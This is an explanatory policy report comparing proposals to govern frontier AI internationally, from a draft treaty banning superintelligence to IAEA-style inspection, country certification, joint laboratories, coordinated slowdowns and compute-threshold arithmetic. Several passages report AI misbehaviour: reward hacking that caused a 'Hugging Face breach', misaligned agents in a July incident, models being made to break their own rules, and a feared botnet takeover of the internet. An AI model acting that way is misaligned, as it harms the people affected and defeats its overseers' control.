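Article I of the proposed treaty obliges each party not to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) or permit activities that materially advance toward it. Article II defines ASI as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the article presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build ASI. An inspector would need to prove only that a developer had exceeded a limit.

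Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council, which decides by consensus, initially consists of the United States and China and can admit other states later. The Coalition Technical Body runs the system from day to day, and either council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency, its director-general can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council's small size is meant to make the treaty quick to amend, but the council could deadlock whenever relations between Washington and Beijing are bad.

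An international agreement would need special provisions for Taiwan, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the model of Taiwan's nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

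Articles IV and V contain the main numerical limits. Article V uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as a unit of computing power.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exemptions |
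| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban, with possible exemptions |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips | Only at declared and monitored sites |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. Their ceiling is slightly below the 2025 frontier. For comparison, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

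The middle band involves the most supervision. A developer must submit its training code and data for review before training starts, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. A French university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would therefore need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. The Technical Body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above the ceiling.

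Companies could keep running the models they already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them, so no treaty could recall them all. The cap on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving these models.

The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. States would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters. Companies would still own their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. A later section covers Articles VI and VII,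 which extend monitoring to chip factories and chip use.

Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more advanced AI chips, and ways of training across scattered computers that would escape monitoring. The Technical Body would classify this work as "controlled" research, which governments monitor, or "prohibited" research, which nobody may fund, publish or teach. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Further articles cover inspections, disputes and action against violators.

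### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues accept that no government was ready to sign such a text in 2025, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. The US–China incident channel and the September Call for Control would fit the first stage, although neither commits anyone to the later ones. States could also phase in the chip rules. In one version, they would register data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, but this would give a state more time to hide smaller clusters.

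A slow start conflicts with another part of Scher and colleagues' argument. They want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would also have to control how people use models, which would be much more invasive. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic makes that judgement look doubtful. If METR is right, a halt in 2027 would have to cover the work companies give to models they already own, and the draft has few provisions for that.

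The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues leave the details of lifting it open, but their possible conditions include an alignment field with years of success at solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on ASI, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Political leaders could also insist on first dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power. A globally monitored project would then cautiously develop AI further. Since the council acts by consensus, the halt would continue until both Washington and Beijing agreed to raise the limits.

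### ControlAI's proposals and the bills of September 2026

ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, wants to begin with national bans. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that states could monitor a prohibition because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He warned that this opportunity could disappear within years as algorithms improve and chips become smaller and more efficient. By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for slower development. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that reaching superintelligence more slowly would do nothing about the danger.

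Miotti's plan differs from the draft agreement mainly in its treatment of China and of international institutions. Scher and colleagues make China a founding member with a veto, and they give an international body the power to pause training. Miotti wants no global regulator. Under his plan, a coalition of strong countries would ban superintelligence at home, seek bilateral agreements with other states and deter anyone who tried to build it, partly through the West's control over chips. Scher and colleagues note, however, that China is already building its own chip supply chain. Miotti's plan would be easier to start because it doesn't need China's consent, but it also gives China less reason to trust the arrangement.

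Miotti cites nuclear non-proliferation as an encouraging precedent because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, however, that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. The world has so far survived those failures, but a single failure to prevent superintelligence might be fatal.

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament that ControlAI had drafted. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* aims to prevent the development of ASI in the United Kingdom, monitor and restrict its precursors, and secure progress towards an international ban. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of ASI as a system that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective"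 the human authorities. This definition will not become outdated as a compute threshold does. However, it might cover a very good hacking program that was mediocre at everything else, and nobody could be sure that a new system met it until the system existed. Much would therefore depend on how the government used its powers over precursors.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The government refused. In *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, Figueiredo (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law but noted that ministers were exploring narrower national security measures. Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome that his bill might not deliver an international agreement by itself.

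In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a harsher law the same month. It would ban ASI permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and courts could dissolve companies that broke the law. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of the bill defines ASI as a system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than surpassing people at everything, and a prosecutor could argue that some 2026 models already meet it.

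Support in Congress for a ban is still growing. On 22 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang had asked the industry to change course but had not called for a ban.

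### The costs of a halt

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean the United States gives up its technological lead, in addition to the lost benefits and financial losses mentioned in the first section. Inspections could also leak secrets, since foreign officials would see training code and data. The draft agreement tries to limit this risk by having inspectors work on site, logging their access and forbidding them to take storage devices away. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, but other members might see these exceptions as unfair or as opportunities to cheat.

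A government could also abuse the system, because registers of chips and lists of AI researchers would be useful to an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Their argument is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, since the surveillance would begin long before the tyranny it was supposed to prevent could arise. The draft also gives China's one-party government a veto over AI research everywhere else, and the promise of narrow powers and transparency doesn't remove that problem.

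The lost benefits might include protection against other disasters. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 reply to Miotti, points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine against it, perhaps even a universal one. It recommends government standards and independent testing, like those used for aviation or nuclear energy. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would keep up, because an attack can be cheap and fast, while protecting everyone is slow. They would also allow specialised medical AI, so a vaccine program might qualify for an exemption. The disagreement is partly about whether specialised systems would be enough. If the best biological research came from general-purpose models, the ceiling would delay it.

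### Scientific consensus and the length of the halt

Critics can fairly object that nobody has defined "broad scientific consensus". AI researchers disagree widely about the danger, as the 2023 survey cited in the first section found. The statement does not specify what share of them would have to agree, or whether philosophers and security experts would count. The UN's scientific panel could summarise experts' views, but it has no mandate to recommend lifting a ban. Drug regulators avoid this problem by checking trial results against criteria they set in advance. Nobody has yet written such criteria for superintelligence (a later section covers what they might contain).

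The draft requires a long record of solved alignment problems, which is easier to check than a consensus. Researchers could, for example, publish predictions of how new models would misbehave and count how often they were right. But the record would come from systems weaker than ASI, and a method that worked on them might fail on something much more capable. Supporters of a prohibition can answer that a vague condition errs on the side of safety, because the ban stays in place while people argue, but this is persuasive only if delay does little harm.

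A vague condition could also make the halt permanent. Either council member could refuse to end it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear that the other would win a renewed race. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they prefer an agreement that allows a long halt because leaders could always shorten it. The difficulty is that leaders could shorten it only by agreeing to do so together.

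The history of arms control suggests that an early collapse is at least as likely. The draft cites the treaties on anti-ballistic missiles and intermediate-range nuclear forces as precedents, but the United States withdrew from both. A collapse could itself be dangerous if states had already accumulated enough chips to race ahead immediately. Article VI therefore allows the council to limit the world's annual production of AI chips.

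### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues call the ban on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They include it because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, one H100 chip could in three years do work that takes 27 today, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. Sudden advances are another danger. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

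The transformer also shows how hard it would be to separate permitted research from prohibited research. Its inventors at Google presented it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and a Technical Body at the time might well have classed their work as a harmless application. To avoid missing such work, officials would have to restrict much research that leads to nothing dangerous, and scientists could not freely discuss whether the restrictions made sense.

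Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. They acknowledge that the constitutionality of this rule remains unsettled. Nuclear weapons research was also easier to restrict, because it needed rare materials and few outsiders could do it, whereas a machine learning researcher can test a small idea on a rented computer. The most persuasive defence of the ban is therefore that a halt on large training runs, if one is necessary, won't last without some limit on research. Anyone who finds that limit unacceptable has a reason to reject a long halt.

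### Safety research without stronger models

A halt might also deprive safety researchers of the systems they need to study. Some faults may appear only in more capable models, and several companies hope to use advanced AI to do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble. The first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to trust the work of systems that might be misaligned.

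The objection has limited force at present, because existing models have faults that nobody can reliably fix. Developers have not eliminated reward hacking, the main cause of the Hugging Face breach, and users can still get frontier models to break their own rules. Researchers could study these problems for years on the models the draft would leave in use, but the limit on further training would hamper them sooner. A team would need an exemption from the Technical Body to retrain a frontier model to find out how such a fault arises, if the experiment took more than 10²³ FLOP.

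## Proposals to allow frontier AI under international supervision

Supporters of international supervision want companies to keep developing frontier AI, provided that someone outside the company checks the work. One supporter, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, think a halt would sacrifice too many benefits.

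### The jobs an international body could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions for international bodies. Four concern the technology: doing safety research, building expert agreement on risks and opportunities, developing frontier models, and widening access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that any such body would have to supervise.

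In 2023 Ho and colleagues found that international efforts existed for only three of the eight jobs. Bodies such as the OECD were building consensus, standards organisations were writing technical norms, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting chip exports to China. The UN's scientific panel has since taken on much of the consensus-building, and the AI security institutes have begun testing models together. At the end of November 2026, no worldwide body yet monitored frontier developers, built frontier models or gave poorer countries access to them.

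### An agency modelled on the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. National regulators, rather than the IAEA, license companies to build reactors. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the agency, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. If a state's declaration doesn't match what inspectors find, the agency's board of 35 states can find the country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

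Under an AI agency of this kind, states would declare their large data centres and training runs, and inspectors would check whether the declarations were accurate. Balakrishnan named the IAEA as one possible model, and the Finnish–Norwegian call of September also asked states to explore an institution that could enable verification. According to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have called for a watchdog that would vet individual models. This would go further than the IAEA does, because developers would submit each new model to the agency, and its experts would decide whether the model met the standard. The agency could not physically stop a release in California, so its members would need national laws that made a refusal binding.

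This kind of accounting suits nuclear material much better than AI. Plutonium is scarce and radioactive, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb. A model's weights are a file, which a thief could copy without leaving anything missing. Enrichment levels also help inspectors judge how dangerous uranium is, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. AI has no such scale, because the same model can help design a medicine or a poison. Chips are more like plutonium than weights are, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. However, as training needed less computing power, inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller data centres.

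The most serious objection is that the IAEA has the least authority over the most powerful states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, and they choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to start with those two countries. Both could also veto Security Council sanctions against themselves.

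Supporters can reply that inspections are useful even if nobody can punish a violator, because each side may be willing to restrain itself once it can see the other doing the same. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their own missile sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, although no higher authority could enforce it. ITWeb reports that in September Guterres compared AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals set up mechanisms to prevent misunderstandings and catastrophe. The supporters' reply holds only while both governments want the arrangement to last.

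An agency might also be too slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. That delay was longer than the time from GPT-4's release to the Bridgetown summit. Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI agency could work with faster expert bodies and leave urgent risks to a small group of frontier states at first. This would help standards get written faster but do less to speed up the resolution of disputes over violations.

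Large companies might also capture the agency. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's idea of an international standards body. Their companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so an agency would probably recruit from these companies and might adopt standards that their products already met. Ho and colleagues would limit the agency to the most advanced systems, which would spare small firms the cost of compliance but would not prevent the rules from being too lenient on large ones. Governments would have to fund the agency themselves and pay its experts enough to keep them from leaving for the companies they inspected.

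### Certification of countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Suppose that a Canadian company wants to sell German hospitals a medical assistant built on its own frontier model, and that both countries belong to the IAIO:

1. The company applies to the Canadian regulator for a licence. The regulator decides under Canadian law, and if it refuses, the company cannot release the model but can appeal to a Canadian court.
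2. The IAIO does not judge the model. Its assessors check whether Canada's rules meet the international standards and whether the regulator enforces them. If so, the IAIO certifies Canada.
3. Germany admits the product because Canada is certified.
4. If Canada fails a later review, Germany has to ban imports of goods that integrate Canadian AI.

Licensing details would vary by country, but every certified country would have to adopt the import ban. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that members could also have to stop exporting AI chips to uncertified countries. A country that stayed outside would then lose customers and chips, giving it a reason to join.

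The main precedent is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and countries can restrict flights from places where regulators do not enforce them. In May 2021 the United States downgraded Mexico's safety rating because the Mexican aviation authority fell short of those standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. The downgrade applied to every Mexican airline, including any that maintained their aircraft carefully. Under the IAIO, a refusal would similarly hurt developers that had obeyed all the rules, giving them a strong reason to press their government to fix its regulator.

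This design would be less intrusive than an IAEA for AI, because foreign officials would mostly examine laws and regulators and would rarely need to see a company's code. But the assessors would also be easier to deceive, because a government could pass strict rules and quietly enforce them leniently against its most successful developer. The assessors could ask for individual licensing files, but they would need enough expertise to recognise a bad decision.

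The threat of exclusion is weakest against the United States, which has about 75% of global AI computing capacity, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, according to the Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If the United States failed or refused certification, members would have to give up most of the world's best AI or ignore their own rule. Trager and colleagues reply that the system could start with a few major players and grow as its trade rules drew in others. That is plausible if the United States is a founder. Otherwise, members would have to be willing to go without American products for long enough to persuade the US government to join.

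Customs officers would also struggle to apply the ban. They can see that a car contains an imported chip, but not which country's model wrote its braking software. Members could require manufacturers to keep records of the models they used, which would work better for large suppliers than for small ones.

The proposal excludes military and intelligence systems because Trager and colleagues think they need different rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions like the EU's for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, which suggests that most governments would insist on this exclusion anyway. A certified country could therefore have excellent rules for companies and a secret military project that nobody checked.

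### A framework convention

In the same speech, Balakrishnan told governments to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Singapore has raised the convention as an option but has not asked states to sign a text. The Council of Europe's convention has the same general form but centres on human rights, whereas Balakrishnan spoke of testing before deployment and clear limits on autonomous systems. Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also called for a common legal framework in his UN address.

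Such a convention would impose no specific duties, such as reporting large training runs or licensing developers, until states added protocols that required them. A state could refuse to ratify a protocol and still remain in the convention.

The climate treaties show how little this can achieve. Nearly every country joined the UN climate convention of 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets, but only for richer countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew, and global emissions kept rising. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target, and the United States has left it twice.

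The ozone treaties started in much the same way but were far more successful. States adopted a convention with few concrete duties in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the protocol took effect in January 1989. Every UN member has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. The protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, gave poorer countries more time to comply and, later, funding, and allowed the parties to tighten existing limits by a vote that bound all of them without new ratification.

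Only a few companies build frontier models or make the chips for them, just as only a few made ozone-destroying chemicals. But three differences make AI harder to regulate internationally. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals with others that did the same job, while a company that gives up a more capable model has no equivalent substitute. Scientists had measurements of the ozone layer, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control at all. And the United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol, but in 2026 it opposes international restraint on AI.

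Slowness is the strongest objection to a convention followed by protocols. Even the ozone treaties took almost four years from the convention to a protocol in force. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can finish would double about 13 times in that period. To save time, states could negotiate the first protocol together with the convention and start with light duties, such as the self-reporting that countries do under the Paris Agreement. They could also copy the ozone rule that lets a majority tighten limits, but governments that distrust the process are unlikely to let a majority bind them.

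Balakrishnan's best argument for a convention is that a lasting approach must give all states a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or large armies. Countries that help write the rules may be more willing to apply them, which matters if frontier training becomes cheap enough to spread to many more places.

### A joint international laboratory

Governments could also do some of the safety research themselves. Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project modelled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion experiment ITER. It would have its own computing power and engineers and would work on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Researchers would apply to join, and the project would obtain models through agreements with developers. If a developer refused, the project would have to study older or openly available models.

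This might matter less than it seems, since Ho and colleagues think researchers can design many tests with ordinary remote access to a model. Research into how a model works inside needs the weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model. They are more concerned that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build dangerous systems, and that those companies might fear visitors would steal their secrets. Joint appointments could reduce the first problem, and strict limits on who sees what could reduce the second, though such limits would also make it harder for other scientists to check the results.

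Ho and colleagues also consider a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced models and give member countries access to them. They compare it partly with the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries that can't buy reactor fuel elsewhere. To join, a state might have to adopt safety rules or limit its military use of AI, and a state that refused would not get the models. But a general-purpose model may be dangerous as delivered, whereas reactor uranium needs much more enrichment before it is useful in a bomb.

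The most ambitious version would make an international laboratory the only place where anyone could build frontier AI. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology, in which an Atomic Development Authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities worldwide. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. China might object to a joint laboratory for the same reason if American companies kept their best models until it opened.

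A single laboratory would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled it could control the first superintelligence, and no rival would exist to notice its mistakes or offer an alternative. Supporters might reply that the present race could give the same power to one company, which is accountable to far fewer people. Ho and colleagues argue that a neutral coalition with strong technology could moderate competition between great powers. The laboratory's board could also require approval from several blocs before a large training run, but this rule would not stop the host country from seizing the building with soldiers. Dividing the chips among several countries, so that none could complete a run alone, would give better protection but slow the work.

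Smaller countries could not build a serious competitor by themselves. If the Korea Times' figures are right, about 10% of the world's computing capacity is outside the United States and China, and most of that is already in use. A safety laboratory, which would not need to train the largest models, is a more realistic use for pooled money.

### Coordinated slowing of development

Since July 2026, the idea with the most support inside AI companies has been to slow development together. A week after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included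 Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the employees wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. People could therefore sign the letter without agreeing on how close the danger was.

By September, Amodei wanted to start slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of agents as misaligned as those in the July breach but more capable could do far more damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

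1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

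Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of capable agents from the models of the time. He likens studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are good enough to learn from, and that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This weakens the objection that a halt would leave safety researchers with nothing useful to study, although Amodei opposes a halt.

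The voluntary form of this plan would not require licences. Companies would set the limits together, and the evaluators would report whether the companies kept to them. Companies could legally refuse to take part. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support; competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, therefore outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

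Democratic countries probably could not gain a year or two by themselves if China is only about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate. Slowing down instead of stopping would make the lead last longer but would not increase the total delay. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies kept their pace, China would catch up after a year, at a level that American companies would otherwise have reached in six months. A longer delay would require China's cooperation or measures that also slowed China.

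Amodei supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stronger protection against model theft, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express). His company, Anthropic, holds that democracies must lead in AI and wants the United States to avoid making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. These positions lead to the strongest objection to his plan, that China has little reason to slow down under an agreement designed to keep it behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept permanent second place. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, partly through "regulatory monopolies", as quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto).

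The best reply is that a loss of control would harm China too, wherever it began. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci suggests that negotiators start from this shared vulnerability, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the strategic arms talks. The United States could also offer China better terms if a small lead matters less than Amodei thinks. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei calls a Chinese lead dangerous without explaining how a slightly better model would bring military domination. Amodei may still be right if AI soon improves itself so fast that a small lead becomes a large one, but then Beijing would have the same reason to fear an American lead.

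The companies' commitment is also in doubt. Musk said "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not prevent accidents inside a laboratory like the one in July. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has begun preparing for a stock market listing and that xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development. An agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from competition. Legislation would help because elected governments would set the limits and could apply them to companies that had not volunteered.

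### What the designs would require of governments

These designs can be combined. For example, a framework convention could create an inspection agency, and a joint laboratory could develop the tests that national regulators use. The designs differ most in what they would require of the United States and China.

| Design | United States | China | Smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Open its companies' data centres to foreign inspectors | Do the same, and reveal how much computing power it has | Declare any large data centres; help fund the agency |
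| Certification of countries | Pass a national licensing law and let outsiders review its regulator | Let outsiders judge whether its regulator enforces the rules | Set up a competent regulator; stop buying uncertified AI |
| Framework convention | Ratify general principles; decide later on each protocol | Same | Ratify and negotiate; gain a say in the rules |
| Joint laboratory | Share models, chips and researchers | Share the same with its main rival | Contribute money and staff; gain access to research |
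| Coordinated slowing | Limit the world's leading developers | Slow down while it is behind and under chip controls | Little at first, with little influence over the pace |

A framework convention would be the easiest arrangement for the United States and China to join, mainly because it would change little at first. An inspection agency or a coordinated slowdown would do more to reduce the immediate danger, but neither could work for long without both countries. Ho and colleagues note that a small club of like-minded states can decide faster but may find it harder to bring in other countries later. For a slowdown of a year or two, speed probably matters more than broad membership. Rules meant to last for decades would need the smaller states as well, since some of those states could eventually have the computing power to break the rules.

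## How a rule decides which AI systems it covers

Licences, inspections, bans and agreed slowdowns all need a way to separate the AI systems they cover from the rest. A licensing law that covered every chatbot would overwhelm the regulator, and a law that missed the most dangerous model would protect nobody. Rules can use three kinds of trigger:

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.
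- A capability threshold is a tested ability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, at which a rule applies.
- A red line is a behaviour or use that a rule prohibits, whatever the size of the system.

Most laws and treaty drafts start with compute, because developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin training.

### Estimating training compute

Two numbers are usually enough for an estimate: the number of weights, or parameters, in the model (N) and the number of tokens in its training data (D). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore

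C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on a similar amount of text but has almost six times as many parameters, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold.

The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many recent models don't. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the smaller figure gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An official who used the larger one would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the EU threshold.

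Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimated 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith could therefore be slightly over the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends requiring both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false report.

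### How the EU threshold works

Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials cannot easily measure that, so the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission describes the procedure:

1. Before a large training run, the developer estimates the total compute. If it expects to exceed 10²⁵, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.
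2. The developer may argue that its model is an exception because it is less capable than the leading ones. The developer has to prove this, and it cannot rely on its safeguards as a reason. The duties apply while the Commission decides.
3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

A training compute threshold lets regulators learn about a model before it exists. Outsiders can also check the compute a developer reports against the chips the developer has, without seeing the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben and colleagues adds that training costs rise with compute, so the rule mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

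### How algorithmic progress erodes a threshold

If better methods and data make training g times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. If efficiency triples each year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would fit under a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold after about 2.1 years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, this would take about 1.3 years.

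Nobody knows the true rate well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. Part of the spread probably arises because researchers measure different things, since better data and later training can raise test scores more than they improve a model's prediction of text. The table shows how much the choice matters.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for 10²⁵ to become 10²⁴ | Time for 10²⁷ to become 10²⁴ |
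|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | under 7 months | 1.7 years |

Some capable models already fall below the EU threshold. Scher and colleagues described DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier in 2025, but they estimate that training took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120B and slightly less for DeepSeek-R1.

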